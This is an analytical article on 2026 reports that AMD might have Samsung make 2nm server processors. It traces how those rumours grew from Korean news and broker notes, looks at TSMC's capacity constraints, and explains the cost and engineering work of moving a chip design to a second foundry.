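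Moving from one CPU per four accelerators to one per accelerator quadruples the number of core chiplets a site needs. As a rough example, a site with 100,000 accelerators and one CPU for every four would need 25,000 CPUs. If each were a Venice with all eight core chiplets, they would contain 200,000 chiplets. One CPU for every two accelerators would raise the total to 400,000, and one for each accelerator would raise it to 800,000. AMD would then need 600,000 more dies on TSMC's newest process than at the first ratio, for the same number of accelerators.

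These are upper estimates, because the Venice family also includes smaller processors and some sites will use older or rival chips. The number of wafers needed for the chiplets would depend on their size and yield.

Some of the new demand comes from machines with no accelerators. Kovar reported that AMD has designed a rack called Helion that holds up to 144 Venice processors, with nearly 74,000 threads in total. That works out to 512 threads per processor, which matches the full-sized Venice, so a full rack would contain 1,152 core chiplets.

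### Why TSMC could not simply make more

TSMC began volume production on N2 in the last quarter of 2025, in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, Taiwan. In January 2026 it said it would spend between $52 billion and $56 billion on plants and equipment that year, up from about $41 billion in 2025. But its chief executive, C. C. Wei, warned analysts that a new plant takes two to three years to build. The 2026 spending would therefore add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027.

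The foundry first has to put up a building with filtered air, very pure water and a large, steady power supply. It then fills it with hundreds of machines, many of them ordered long in advance. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns. Engineers install and adjust the machines, run test wafers, and look for the causes of failed dies until the yield is good enough. Customers test chips from the new plant before they accept them. Even then, each wafer takes several months to pass through the factory.

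A manufacturer can add capacity faster if it has space in a finished building. In April, Intel said it was directing most of its capital spending towards equipment that would raise wafer output in 2026 and 2027. Its new site in Ohio, announced in January 2022, was still under heavy construction in October 2026. Intel had slowed that project to save money, so Ohio is a poor guide to how fast a company can build, but it does show why starting new plants could not end a shortage that appeared in spring 2026.

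### The claim that TSMC is booked through 2028

This claim appeared in coverage of the AMD talks at least as early as the Edaily article, which Nenni posted in translation. Edaily wrote that a "significant volume" of TSMC's capacity at 2nm and below was "already pre-booked until after 2028". It prefaced this with "It is understood" and named no source.

Later reports repeated the claim with fewer qualifications but added no evidence for it. On 7 May, Farooqui (2026) wrote in SamMobile that TSMC was "believed" to have booked much of this capacity through 2028 and beyond. Shortly afterwards, Saleem stated as fact that TSMC's advanced capacity was "choked till 2028".

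The claim is plausible, given how foundries allot capacity. A customer forecasts how many wafers it will need, often several years ahead, and places firm orders closer to the date. When capacity on a process is scarce, the foundry can ask for prepayment or a commitment to pay for a minimum number of wafers, even if the customer no longer wants them. Large customers that commit early have an advantage because the foundry can plan its plants around their orders. A chip designer that realizes late that it needs more wafers can get only the remaining capacity, unless another customer gives up its share.

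Nenni, who doubted that AMD would leave TSMC, wrote that TSMC was expanding N2 capacity "very aggressively" and that it builds plants to meet orders it already has. If he is right, customers reserve much of a plant before it opens, whether or not demand is strong. A report that they have booked most of TSMC's capacity for 2028 would then partly reflect how the company normally works.

The claim also doesn't identify who booked the capacity. AMD was an early N2 customer, so some of the reserved capacity must be its own. Without knowing AMD's share, one can't tell whether it was shut out or had simply reserved early, like other customers.

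AMD's later statements point towards the second possibility, at least for 2027. Su visited Taiwan in October 2026, met TSMC and other suppliers, and said afterwards that AMD would substantially increase its supply in the coming year, according to Wheatley. In November she told analysts that AMD had worked to secure the wafers, substrates, packaging and memory for its growth. When an analyst asked whether demand would exceed supply if AMD could get more components, Su replied that AMD was planning deployments with customers and working with suppliers to increase output, according to Kovar. Her answer doesn't establish whether AMD was turning orders away.

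If AMD has the wafers for its 2027 plan, it would need Samsung mainly for demand beyond that plan or for later years.

### Capacity that phone-chip companies gave up

Saleem reported that AMD had boosted its first-quarter earnings by taking over 4nm and 5nm capacity that the phone-chip designers Qualcomm and MediaTek had recently given up. AMD reportedly used the capacity to make large numbers of its older 5nm CPUs.

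In May, Su said that AMD was shipping "a lot of Genoas" as well as the newer Turin. Genoa is the fourth generation of EPYC, released in 2022, and TSMC makes its core chiplets at 5nm. Customers who couldn't get enough new processors were evidently willing to buy a design more than three years old, and AMD had obtained the wafers to make it.

The timing is less convincing, because wafers take months to process and the dies then need packaging and testing. AMD would have had to take over the capacity well before the end of 2025 to sell many of the resulting chips by March 2026. The transfer more likely helped later quarters.

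AMD uses the same core chiplets in many of its desktop and server processors, so it can also send more of them to servers when PC sales are weak. C.J. Muse of Cantor Fitzgerald assumed on the May call that AMD was already doing this. Su described the PC market in reply but did not confirm it. AMD should be able to shift more chiplets in 2027, when it expects industry PC shipments to fall by a double-digit percentage.

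This lets AMD sell more Genoa and Turin processors while Venice production grows, but it adds no 2nm wafers, so customers who want the newest processor still depend on N2.

### Demand after the fall in AI shares

Shares in AI companies fell sharply in autumn 2026, and Intel's were among the worst hit. They lost more than 30% on 30 October, the day after its results, according to Wheatley. Investors were reacting to a weak forecast, mainly due to PCs, and to doubts about whether Intel could supply enough chips. *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record* (Martin, 2026) quoted Tan as saying that Intel's immediate priority was more supply to meet "extraordinary demand" for its Xeon server chips.

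AMD reported four days later, after a week of selling in AI chip shares, and its forecasts for server processors had risen since the spring. The demand forecasts therefore held up through the first part of the fall in share prices. Su predicted that data centre CPU revenue would double two days before technology shares dropped heavily again on 5 November, so her prediction did not account for those losses. On 2 December, *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key* (Lee, 2026), published by the South Korean outlet IT Chosun, still described a bottleneck at TSMC, though a journalist's view of supply is a weak substitute for a new forecast from AMD or Intel.

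Lower share prices reduce CPU orders only if they lead customers to build fewer data centres, most likely by making construction harder to finance. An analyst asked Su in November whether customers would have the money and land for roughly 3 gigawatts of AMD systems planned for 2027. According to Kovar, she said that AMD had a clear view of the available land, power and buildings and knew which data centres would receive its accelerators. Her reported answer addressed land more fully than money. AMD is itself investing in some of its customers, with $1 billion in Meta and a commitment of $5 billion to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models.

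Shortages can also make demand look larger than it is. Buyers who fear being left without chips tend to order more than they need, or to order from two suppliers at once, and cancel when deliveries improve. AMD and Intel rely partly on customers' forecasts, and in 2026 those customers had a strong incentive to overstate their needs.

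## May 2026: what was reported and what it rested on

The reports of May 2026 go back to two South Korean documents. A news article of 7 May covered talks between AMD and Samsung. A stockbroker's note of 11 May was about a possible order for a notebook processor and did not name AMD. Within days, English-language sites merged the two into a story that went further than either.

### The Edaily article

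Gong Ji-yu, a reporter at Edaily, wrote the article behind the coverage of 7 May. Its central claim, in the English translation that Nenni posted, is that Samsung's foundry division was "advancing discussions" with AMD about 2nm chip orders. Gong wrote that the talks followed Lisa Su's visit to Pyeongtaek in March and that results should "materialize soon".

Gong attributed this to "industry sources", without saying whether they worked for Samsung, AMD, a supplier or a bank. The article has no comment from either company and does not specify a product, number of wafers, price or start date. A subheading mentions CPUs for AMD's next generation of AI chips, but Venice appears only in the caption to a photograph of Su on stage in Las Vegas in January.

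The wording is also inconsistent. In the first sentence, the companies are beginning discussions, but the headline is "AMD Entrusts 2nm to Samsung", and a later paragraph explains the motives for "AMD's decision to partner with Samsung Electronics". Nothing in between shows that AMD had moved from discussions to a decision. The translation may account for some of this, but anyone who read only the headline would have thought there was a deal.

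Little of the article was new. The companies had already promised talks about foundry work in their March memorandum, and the December 2025 reports had named 2nm. Gong mainly added that the talks were making progress. The article's timing fits badly with the earlier reports, in which the two companies were discussing SF2P before the end of 2025 and would decide in January. Perhaps they resumed talks in the spring after a disappointing test, or perhaps one set of sources was wrong. The article's "soon" is much harder to check than the date the December sources gave, which readers could see pass without an announcement.

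### What the first retellings added

*AMD Eyes Samsung 2nm Tech As Alternative In Tackling Wafer Supply Constraints*, by Mujtaba on Wccftech, credited Edaily and quoted Gong's paragraph about the sources. But the headline put the talks in "Advanced Stages", a phrase that isn't in the translation and that means the talks are nearly finished, not just advancing.

Mujtaba also wrote that AMD would use Samsung mainly for Venice and for Verano, another EPYC server processor, and included accelerators among the chips under discussion. Gong had not mentioned Verano or accelerators, and Mujtaba gave no other source for them. In the same article, Mujtaba noted that TSMC had confirmed Venice's core chiplets as the first product on its N2 process.

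Other sites made smaller changes. Farooqui turned Gong's "results" into a deal that AMD might soon sign, although talks can also lead to another round of tests or to nothing. A day later, The Technology Express' *Samsung Nears AMD 2nm AI Chip Deal* presented the December reports, the memorandum and the Edaily article as stages of one continuous negotiation, which the memorandum had supposedly "formalized". That made three separate and rather thin pieces of evidence look like steady progress towards a contract.

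### The Daishin note and the notebook processor

The second document came from Daishin Securities, a brokerage in Seoul. Ryu and Seo (2026), in *새로운 역사의 시작점에서* ("At the starting point of a new history"), advised clients to buy shares in Samsung and SK Hynix, mostly because of memory chips. They raised their target price for Samsung from 330,000 won to 450,000 when the shares were trading at 268,500.

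A table in the note lists business that Samsung's foundry had or might win on each process. The 2nm list starts with Samsung's own Exynos 2600 and Tesla's AI chips, followed by Qualcomm and several smaller customers. The last entry covers additional orders. Ryu and Seo wrote that "visibility" was growing for new orders from a North American fabless company for a notebook CPU and from a cloud provider for a custom chip.

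When brokers say that something has better visibility, they mean they are more confident it will happen, not that a customer has signed. In the Qualcomm entry of the same table, Ryu and Seo estimated that Samsung had won an order for a new phone processor, but they didn't use that wording for the notebook CPU.

The table cites only Daishin's own research. Brokers talk to companies and their suppliers, so the notebook entry may reflect real information. But Daishin was also making a case for buying Samsung shares in the note, and the prospect of more foundry customers strengthened that case. At the time, Daishin rated 90.6% of the companies it covered a "buy" and none "underperform", so optimism from its analysts carries little information.

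AMD's name came from Jukan, the tipster behind the 2025 report of a cancelled 4nm order. According to Saleem, Jukan cited the note as evidence that Samsung had probably won the order, and later added that "it looks like AMD". That was a reasonable guess, since AMD sells notebook processors and was reportedly in talks with Samsung, but Apple was also a possibility. Apple designs the processors for its own notebooks, and Farooqui had mentioned four days earlier that it was believed to be discussing a foundry deal with Samsung. Qualcomm makes notebook processors too, but it is a less likely candidate because the table lists it separately.

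Saleem then wrote that AMD appeared to have settled on Samsung for Venice and Verano, attributing this to Daishin while calling the report a "speculative reverie". Daishin's note mentions neither processor. ProPakistani's *Samsung Reporetedly Secures Major 2nm CPU Order from AMD* repeated both versions, giving notebook CPUs in one paragraph and the two server processors in the next. Digital Citizen's later *Samsung may have won AMD’s 2nm CPU order* mentioned only the server processors in its opening.

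| Account | State of the order | Customer | Chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryu and Seo | becoming more likely | unnamed North American fabless company | notebook CPU |
| Jukan, according to Saleem | probably won | "looks like AMD" | notebook CPU |
| Saleem | apparently won | AMD | Venice and Verano |
| ProPakistani | "secures" in the headline, less certain in the text | AMD, probably | notebook CPU, then Venice and Verano |
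| Digital Citizen | may have been won | AMD, probably | Venice and Verano |

AMD would have to prepare separate designs for Venice and a notebook processor and hand each to the foundry. Its mainstream notebook chips combine a modest number of cores with graphics and display circuits, usually on one die, and have to run on a battery. Venice has far more cores and doesn't need display circuits. Su described it as optimised for cloud computing, high throughput and the servers that manage accelerators, according to Focus Taiwan's *AMD CEO says rapid AI growth brings CPUs back into focus* (2026).

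AMD uses some core chiplets in more than one product line, so one die could in principle serve both servers and large, powerful notebooks. But Saleem described the full Venice with its 32-core chiplets, which no analyst would call a notebook CPU. The Daishin entry therefore did not confirm that Samsung would make Venice. Either the stories about Venice had the wrong chip, or the entry was about a different one.

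For the same reason, the note is weak support for Gong's article. Both could be true if AMD was discussing several chips, or if Gong's sources knew only that the talks concerned CPUs. A notebook order could also ease the server shortage if AMD had planned to make the notebook chip on N2, because it could then use those wafers for server chips. Neither Gong nor the Daishin analysts made that argument.

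### AMD's announcement about Venice

Ten days after the Daishin note, AMD (2026) announced that it was increasing production of Venice on TSMC's 2nm process in Taiwan and planned to do the same later at TSMC's Arizona site. AMD's *Press Releases* page lists the announcement at 1:35 am Eastern time on 21 May, which was still 20 May in California. AMD called Venice the first high-performance computing product to reach this stage of production on the 2nm process. It also planned to use TSMC's 2nm technology for Verano.

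This rules out the possibility that AMD needed Samsung to get Venice to market. Saleem had called Samsung AMD's next best option for making Venice and Verano in sufficient volume before their launch. But Venice took 13 months to reach this production stage at TSMC after AMD announced its tape-out, the handover of the finished design, in April 2025. To sell a Samsung version at launch in 2026, AMD would have needed a second design for SF2P at about the same time. According to the December reports, Samsung was still preparing its first shared test wafer.

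The announcement also casts doubt on how much the English-language sites knew about AMD's plans. Saleem and ProPakistani had both expected Verano to use Zen 7, the core design that follows Venice's, but AMD described Verano as a sixth-generation EPYC, the same generation as Venice.

The release does not rule out a Samsung order for another chip, such as a notebook processor, an I/O die or a later server generation. AMD also didn't describe TSMC as the only manufacturer of Venice, so it could in principle add a Samsung version later. Samsung's absence from the release is only weak evidence against a deal, because the release quotes TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, and AMD was unlikely to discuss a TSMC competitor in such an announcement.

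Su was in Taipei that week. TrendForce's *AMD’s Lisa Su Reportedly to Visit TSMC for 2nm Capacity* (2026) cited a Taiwanese newspaper report that she might meet Wei to secure more 2nm and packaging capacity. The Manila Times' *AMD ramping up Taiwan capacity as global CPU market tightens* (2026) reported that on 22 May she called the CPU market "tight", but expected AMD's supply to rise in every quarter of 2026 and to be significantly larger in 2027. AMD was investing alongside Taiwanese partners to have enough capacity through 2029. She also said that AMD's early "bet on TSMC" had turned out very well.

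A company that needed more chips than TSMC could supply might behave this way, asking TSMC for more while also talking to Samsung, but a company preparing to leave TSMC wouldn't. Neither account of Su's remarks in Taipei mentions Samsung. She was blunter in July 2023, when reporters in Taiwan asked about South Korean reports that AMD might move 3nm production to Samsung. She replied, "Do you trust Korean media?", according to The Asia Business Daily's *AMD CEO "Do You Trust Korean Media?"*. MediaTek's chief executive, Rick Tsai, responded to similar speculation in May 2026 by calling TSMC the company's "most important and long-term" partner, according to TrendForce's *MediaTek CEO Reaffirms TSMC as Key Long-Term Partner* (2026). A company can praise TSMC this way and still give a second foundry a small share of its work.

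### Whether AMD would gain from a second foundry

Nenni thought the story unlikely. He compared AMD's relationship with TSMC to flying first class and found it hard to believe that AMD would give that up "to fly coach". He had been unable to confirm within the industry that customers were leaving TSMC, and all the new 2nm designs he saw were for TSMC's N2 process. He expected N2 to lead its rivals in design wins by even more than TSMC's 3nm process had. In his experience, Samsung had spent more than 15 years promising to be first and best and then disappointing customers, especially on yield.

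His argument is strong if TSMC can make everything AMD wants. Suppose, with invented figures, that a processor sells for $1,000 and costs $400 to make at TSMC but $600 at Samsung, because more dies fail. Moving one processor to Samsung would cost AMD $200, on top of the expense of a second design. If TSMC has no more wafers to sell, however, each processor made at Samsung is an extra sale that earns AMD $400. If the second design cost $300 million, AMD would recover it after selling 750,000 extra processors.

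Commenters on Nenni's post made the same point without the arithmetic. One argued that AMD had lost server sales between about 2004 and 2007 because it lacked a second manufacturer, and that any saleable chips from Samsung's spare factories would now be a gain. Chips were in short supply. *GPU Fades, CPU Rises*, in The Asia Business Daily, reported that customers placing new orders for TSMC's 3nm process in early 2026 waited 52 to 78 weeks, and that CPU delivery times had risen from a week or two to between 8 and 12 weeks.

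Samsung could also take on part of the risk by charging for working dies instead of whole wafers, so that it pays for the defective ones. Nenni noted that Samsung sometimes does this and called it "a great deal".

This reply is weak because it assumes the shortage will last until the Samsung chip is ready. Yang Guang-lei, a director at National Taiwan University of Science and Technology, told Herald Business that chip capacity was "far below demand" but that oversupply could follow once the boom slowed. AMD might then be committed to buying the $600 version while TSMC had spare wafers. AMD also has to consider how TSMC would react. One participant wondered whether TSMC would punish AMD for going elsewhere, while another thought large customers should use a second foundry at least once to limit TSMC's prices.

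That last argument matters for reading the May reports. AMD could gain from talking to Samsung even if it never placed an order, because a credible alternative would help it bargain with TSMC. Besides more supply, AMD may also have wanted production in more than one region, which DIGITIMES Asia's *Weekly news roundup* (2026) gave as the main reason for the interest of AMD and others in Samsung and Intel. AMD's plan for Venice in Arizona already partly meets that aim without a new foundry.

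On balance, the reply to Nenni holds for a limited order, especially one priced per working die, but it doesn't justify moving AMD's main server processor away from a process that already works.

### From rumour to product

A foundry relationship usually starts with private talks, which the public hears about from unnamed sources and the companies rarely confirm. When a news outlet reported that Samsung and Google were discussing a chip design called Icefish, both companies declined to comment, according to The Investor. But Samsung has said that it was discussing 2nm chips with large technology companies, without naming them (AllMind AI's *Samsung Electronics expects to win more customers for advanced logic chips*).

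Companies may then sign an MOU, which they normally publish themselves because publicity is one of its main purposes. Outsiders usually learn of test chips only through leaks, such as the reports of SF2P tests for AMD that TrendForce relayed in December 2025. A successful test shows that the process might suit the customer, but it doesn't commit the customer to using it.

Tape-out comes when the customer finishes designing a real product. By then it has spent heavily on engineers and on masks, the patterned plates the factory uses to print each layer. Some companies announce a tape-out to show they are on schedule, as AMD did with Venice, while others wait until the product launch. The binding contract can come before or after tape-out, depending on whether the customer needs to reserve capacity early.

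South Korean stock-exchange rules require a company of Samsung's size to disclose any supply contract worth at least 2.5% of its previous year's revenue. Financial News (2025) reported that Samsung made such a filing in July 2025 for a foundry contract equal to 7.6% of its annual sales and running to the end of 2033. Samsung withheld the customer's name, citing confidentiality, but the customer turned out to be Tesla. A filing for an AMD contract might therefore have given its value and end date without naming AMD.

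The threshold is high because Samsung is so large. Ryu and Seo put its 2025 revenue at about 334 trillion won, so a 2026 contract would have to be worth roughly 8.3 trillion won, or $5.7 billion, for the rule to apply. At an assumed price of $20,000 a wafer, that is about 285,000 wafers. Samsung could therefore sign a substantial first order from AMD without filing anything. The lack of a filing in May is evidence against a very large contract, but only weak evidence against a smaller one.

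Companies can also announce contracts voluntarily, particularly when they are large enough to impress investors. In July 2026 Samsung and Broadcom announced an agreement worth $200 billion through 2030 (Leong, 2026, *Samsung Wins $200 Billion Broadcom Contract For 2nm AI Chips*). Volume production is the hardest stage to hide because the customer wants to sell the chip, independent laboratories can cut it open and identify the process, and AMD lists its main manufacturers in its annual report.

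At the end of May 2026, public evidence indicated that AMD and Samsung were still in talks. A published MOU committed them to discuss foundry work, and unnamed sources had described tests on SF2P. There was no public sign of a tape-out, and the claims that AMD had placed an order all traced back to a broker's expectation about a customer the broker had not named. Gong had expected results soon, but nearly six weeks later, TrendForce's *Samsung Foundry Reportedly in Talks with AMD for 2028 CPU Production* (2026) cited sources who said the two companies were still in discussions.

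## June 2026: a 2028 start date and the work of moving a chip to a second foundry

On 17 June 2026 Nikkei Asia, the English-language news service of the Japanese publisher Nikkei, reported that AMD was "in talks to build some future CPUs with Samsung from 2028", as quoted in PC Gamer's *AMD is said to be holding talks with Samsung*. A 2028 start fits the time a company needs to prepare a processor for a new foundry. But anyone who knows how chips are designed could have guessed that year, so the fit is weak evidence that Nikkei's source knew AMD's plans.

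### One sentence about AMD

Nikkei's report was mainly about a rise in enquiries at Samsung from companies that could not get enough advanced capacity at TSMC, and AMD was a small part of it. Nikkei cited six industry insiders for the rise, according to a Central News Agency summary carried in PR Times' *TSMC's Advanced Chip Capacity Tightens, Samsung Foundry Sees Surge in Inquiries* (2026). Two sources described talks between Samsung and the Chinese carmaker BYD, but only one described the talks with AMD. TrendForce attributed the AMD claim to "sources", while PC Gamer quotes Nikkei as crediting "one source with knowledge of the situation".

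In May, Edaily expected the talks to produce results "soon", while Nikkei's 2028 date is for manufacturing. Both could be right, since a contract signed in the summer of 2026 would be unlikely to produce chips for sale before 2028. Edaily wrote about 2nm chips, but Nikkei's sentence about AMD mentions CPUs without giving a process, so it doesn't confirm a 2nm order. PC Gamer thought the talks might concern Samsung's older 4nm process. Nikkei also named no products, not even Venice, Verano or the accelerators that Mujtaba had listed in May.

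Nikkei was also more cautious. Edaily had reported AMD's "decision" to work with Samsung, whereas Nikkei described negotiations and listed what might stop them, including Samsung's lower yields and the cost of designing for two foundries. Nikkei's account is therefore more believable, but it still relies on a single source, who may also have been one of Edaily's.

In the Central News Agency's translation, AMD is negotiating to "co-produce" CPUs with Samsung, which could suggest that TSMC and Samsung would make the same chip. The English wording that PC Gamer quoted doesn't imply this. Samsung might equally make a different AMD product, or only one part of a product.

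Nikkei reported that Google was considering Samsung for its next Axion server processor, also around 2028. In November, Voltgrid News' *Samsung 2nm Reportedly Eyed for Graviton 6, Axion 3 Orders From 2028* (2026) relayed a similar claim about server processors from Amazon and Google, but neither they nor Samsung had confirmed it. The dates probably match because a customer that starts on a 2nm design in 2026 will usually have chips to sell in 2028.

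### Why AMD can't send Samsung a TSMC design

Engineers first describe a processor in code that specifies what its circuits do in each clock cycle but not where they sit on the silicon. AMD could reuse nearly all of this code at Samsung. But a foundry manufactures from a layout, a map of billions of shapes across dozens of layers, and AMD would have to redo almost all of it.

The work would begin with Samsung's process design kit, a set of files that describes how Samsung's transistors behave at different voltages and temperatures, and how narrow and how close together the shapes on each layer may be. TSMC and Samsung each have their own variant of the gate-all-around transistor, as All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* explains. Two wires that satisfy TSMC's rules may be too close together for Samsung's factory to print reliably. Foundries also provide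 their kits in confidence, so AMD could not legally give Samsung a file containing TSMC's circuits even if the two factories were identical.

The cell libraries would also change. A standard cell is a small ready-made circuit that performs one logical operation or stores one bit, and design software assembles most of a processor from millions of copies of them. Samsung's cells differ from TSMC's in dimensions, connection points and speed. AMD tunes many cells for its fastest circuits and would have to repeat that work. It would also have to redo its tuning of the memory blocks that form a processor's caches, which take up much of a core chiplet.

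The circuits that connect a processor to memory, storage and other chips are harder to move. They are partly analogue, which means they use continuously varying voltages instead of just ones and zeros, and engineers must design them largely by hand for each process. Chip designers often license these blocks from specialist suppliers such as Synopsys and Cadence. If no supplier has a suitable block for SF2P, AMD must pay a supplier to develop one or design its own, then check that it works in a manufactured chip. Suppliers have more reason to prepare blocks for N2 because TSMC has more customers to buy them.

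Once the cells and blocks are ready, software places them on the chip and draws the wires between them. Engineers then check that every signal arrives on time. In a processor running at 5 gigahertz, for example, each cycle lasts 200 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). If a signal passed through 12 cells in one cycle, and each took 15 picoseconds at TSMC, including the wire to the next, the signal would take 180 picoseconds and arrive in time. If the equivalent cells at Samsung took 17 picoseconds each, it would take 204, and the circuit would fail at full speed.

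If a signal path is too slow, the engineers could swap in faster cells, but those leak more current. They could also move the cells closer together, or spread the work over two clock cycles, which means changing the design code and checking it again. Alternatively, AMD could leave the path as it is and sell the chip at a lower speed of 4.9 gigahertz. This stage takes months even with good software, because a processor has millions of paths and repairing one often disturbs its neighbours.

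Meanwhile, AMD can test pieces of the design on a multi-project wafer, which is how its work on SF2P was expected to begin, according to the December 2025 reports. The pieces might include memory arrays, an interface circuit and perhaps one processor core. AMD would measure whether they ran as fast as Samsung's models predicted. If they were slower, AMD could still drop the project cheaply, before paying for a full set of masks.

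### From tape-out to chips for sale

*Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (Nam, 2026) describes the steps after tape-out. The design goes through validation, and the foundry makes the masks. The foundry then runs wafers to produce engineering samples, which the customer has to approve before mass production.

When the first samples come back, engineers check whether the chip starts, runs an operating system and reaches its intended speed, because simulation never catches every fault. If the error is in the upper layers of wiring, the foundry can often correct it by making a few new masks and using them to finish wafers it set aside partway through production. If the error is in the transistors, the foundry has to start again from bare silicon, which takes several more months.

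Qualification adds time even if the samples work. Engineers commonly run chips for 1,000 hours, about six weeks, at high temperature and raised voltage to expose early failures. Buyers of server processors also test them in their own machines before placing large orders. The foundry then starts more wafers each week and works to fix the causes of failed dies.

An AI chip built to automotive standards typically takes 12 to 18 months to go from tape-out to volume production, according to Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site. Carmakers demand stricter tests than laptop makers do, but Venice, which isn't meant for cars, still took 13 months from the announcement of its tape-out to the start of its production ramp. The lower half of the range therefore seems reasonable for AMD.

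The work before tape-out is harder for outsiders to time. Tesla confirmed in October 2025 that both TSMC and Samsung would make its AI5 chip, and a Samsung engineer announced the tape-out of Samsung's version in July 2026. The two announcements were about nine months apart, but that excludes any work Tesla and Samsung had done before the first one.

If AMD had begun laying out a chip for Samsung when Nikkei's report appeared, and needed nine to twelve months, it would have reached tape-out between March and June 2027. Volume production would follow 12 to 18 months later, between March and December 2028. Chips in January 2028 would need a tape-out by about the end of 2026. A serious fault in the first samples could delay production by half a year. "From 2028" is therefore realistic, but late 2028, when a brokerage's roadmap placed AMD's chips in October, is more plausible than early 2028.

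The date also suits AMD's plans. The processor generation after Venice's, which is based on the Zen 7 core and includes a server chip code-named Florence, is due in 2028, according to Shilov (2026), in *AMD reveals CPU architecture roadmap through 2028, following Zen 6 'Venice' launch*. Since AMD has to lay out a new core at that point anyway, it can choose circuits that work on both foundries' processes from the beginning, which is easier than converting a finished chip. Lisa Su told reporters in Seoul in October that companies in the industry needed to plan three to five years ahead together, according to 권 and 황. Talks in 2026 about production in 2028 were rather late by that standard.

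### What a second version would cost

The usual figure for designing a 2nm chip is $725 million, an estimate by the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS) for a fairly large chip. Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* reports that software accounts for about $314 million of this and verification (checking the design) for about $154 million.

*TSMC’s 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit* (TrendForce, 2025) gives the same number, citing a Taiwanese newspaper that attributes it to supply-chain sources. The exact match suggests that those sources were repeating IBS, so this is probably a single estimate. The estimate also predates volume production at 2nm.

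AMD would spend less than $725 million to have Samsung make a processor that TSMC already makes. Programs written for the TSMC version would run on the Samsung version, so most of the software cost would not recur. Much of the verification would also carry over because it concerns the design code, but AMD would have to check the new layout from scratch. Subtracting software from the $725 million leaves $411 million, and subtracting verification as well leaves $257 million.

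Even that may be too high, because IBS assumed a company with no existing circuit designs, as TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* points out. AMD has plenty, but few are adapted to Samsung's process, so it would save less on a Samsung design than on another one for TSMC. A few hundred million dollars is a fair guess for a large chip, and a small one should cost less.

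Nikkei's report noted that only well-funded chip designers can usually afford two foundries. AMD can, with quarterly revenue of more than $11 billion, but whether it should depends on how many chips it can spread the cost over. A second layout costing $250 million would add $25 to the cost of each processor if AMD made 10 million of them, or $250 if it made one million. AMD could absorb $250 on a server processor that sells for thousands of dollars, but that amount would wipe out the profit on a cheap laptop chip.

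### The same chip from both foundries

A company that has both foundries make the same chip can move orders to whichever has capacity, but it has to pay for two layouts and sell both versions as one product.

Apple had both Samsung and TSMC make the A9, the processor in the iPhone 6s of 2015. Samsung used a 14nm process and TSMC a 16nm one. The teardown company Chipworks measured Samsung's die at 96 square millimetres and TSMC's at 104.5. Buyers could not choose which chip they got, and some soon compared the two. In a benchmark that kept the processor constantly busy, phones with TSMC's chip ran longer on a charge, by more than an hour in some tests. Apple replied that such tests did not reflect normal use, and that battery life varied by only 2 to 3% in practice. *Consumer Reports* ran its own tests and found hardly any difference.

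Both results can be true, because a phone's processor is idle most of the time. That is less reassuring for AMD, whose server customers try to keep their processors busy and pay for the electricity. Apple went back to a single foundry, TSMC, a year later for its next phone processor, the A10.

Qualcomm's experience shows how large the gap between foundries can be. Samsung made Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 phone processor, launched in December 2021, on a 4nm process. In May 2022 Qualcomm announced the 8+ Gen 1, largely the same design on TSMC's 4nm process. It advertised 10% faster processor cores and graphics, each using up to 30% less power. Qualcomm had reason to choose flattering figures, and it may have improved the design in other ways. Still, it gave its next several flagship phone chips to TSMC. The comparison doesn't carry over to SF2P, which uses a different kind of transistor,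 but even half that gap would be awkward between two processors with the same model number.

AMD would have to either sell the two versions as separate models or rate both at the speed and power of the worse one, which would waste some of the performance it pays TSMC for. Large cloud companies would probably want to test each version before using it. With separate models and tests, AMD would lose much of the freedom to switch orders between foundries that justified making the chip at both.

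Tesla is now attempting something similar with AI5, a chip for its cars and robots. DQIndia's *Musk signals Tesla AI5 mass production delay to 2027* relays a report that TSMC will make the chip on a 3nm process and Samsung on a 2nm one. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the two versions would differ slightly because the foundries "translate designs to physical form differently", but that Tesla wanted its software to work identically on both.

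EVwire, another electric-vehicle news site, explains that this led to two tape-outs. Tesla announced in April 2026 that it had completed its design, and in July a Samsung engineer, James Kim, wrote on LinkedIn that the Samsung version had taped out. Kim deleted the post after news outlets reported on it. Tom's Hardware's *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry* infers that TSMC's version was several months ahead.

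A prototype that Musk showed in April complicates this order of events. Nam reads its marking, "KR 2613", to mean it came from Korea in the 13th week of 2026, over three months before Kim's post. Samsung may have made an earlier version of the chip before the July tape-out. The marking could also refer to the package rather than the die inside.

Musk said on 22 July that he expected high-volume production of Tesla's AI5 chip around the middle of 2027 (황, *테슬라, AI5 칩 내년 중반 양산⋯삼성 파운드리 반등 기대감*, iNews24, 2026). Samsung expects volume production of Tesla's chips at its Texas plant in the second half of 2027 (*Samsung’s Texas fab enters production for Tesla’s AI5 chip on 2nm*, Electrek, 2026). In June 2024, Musk promised AI5 in cars by the second half of 2025. The second foundry doesn't explain that delay, since Tesla did not finish the design until April 2026.

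So far, the arrangement has not freed Tesla from shortages. In November, *Tesla's AI5 Chip Goes to TSMC Affiliate GUC* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a Taiwanese report that scarce 3nm capacity at TSMC could delay the chip's wide use in cars until 2028. Samsung's version should help with such a shortage, but if Samsung starts volume production only in the second half of 2027, it will have little time to make up the shortfall that year. Tesla also can't switch its cars over gradually as small batches of chips arrive. Musk has said that it needs several hundred thousand finished AI5 boards first.

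For AMD, AI5 is useful evidence that a customer can take a design through tape-out on Samsung's 2nm process. The evidence will be better once Tesla is using both versions and outsiders can compare them.

### Moving one chiplet

AMD builds many of its processors from several dies, so it could have Samsung make one die and leave the rest with TSMC, an option Apple and Qualcomm lacked. AMD divided its 2019 server processors between TSMC and GlobalFoundries in much the same way.

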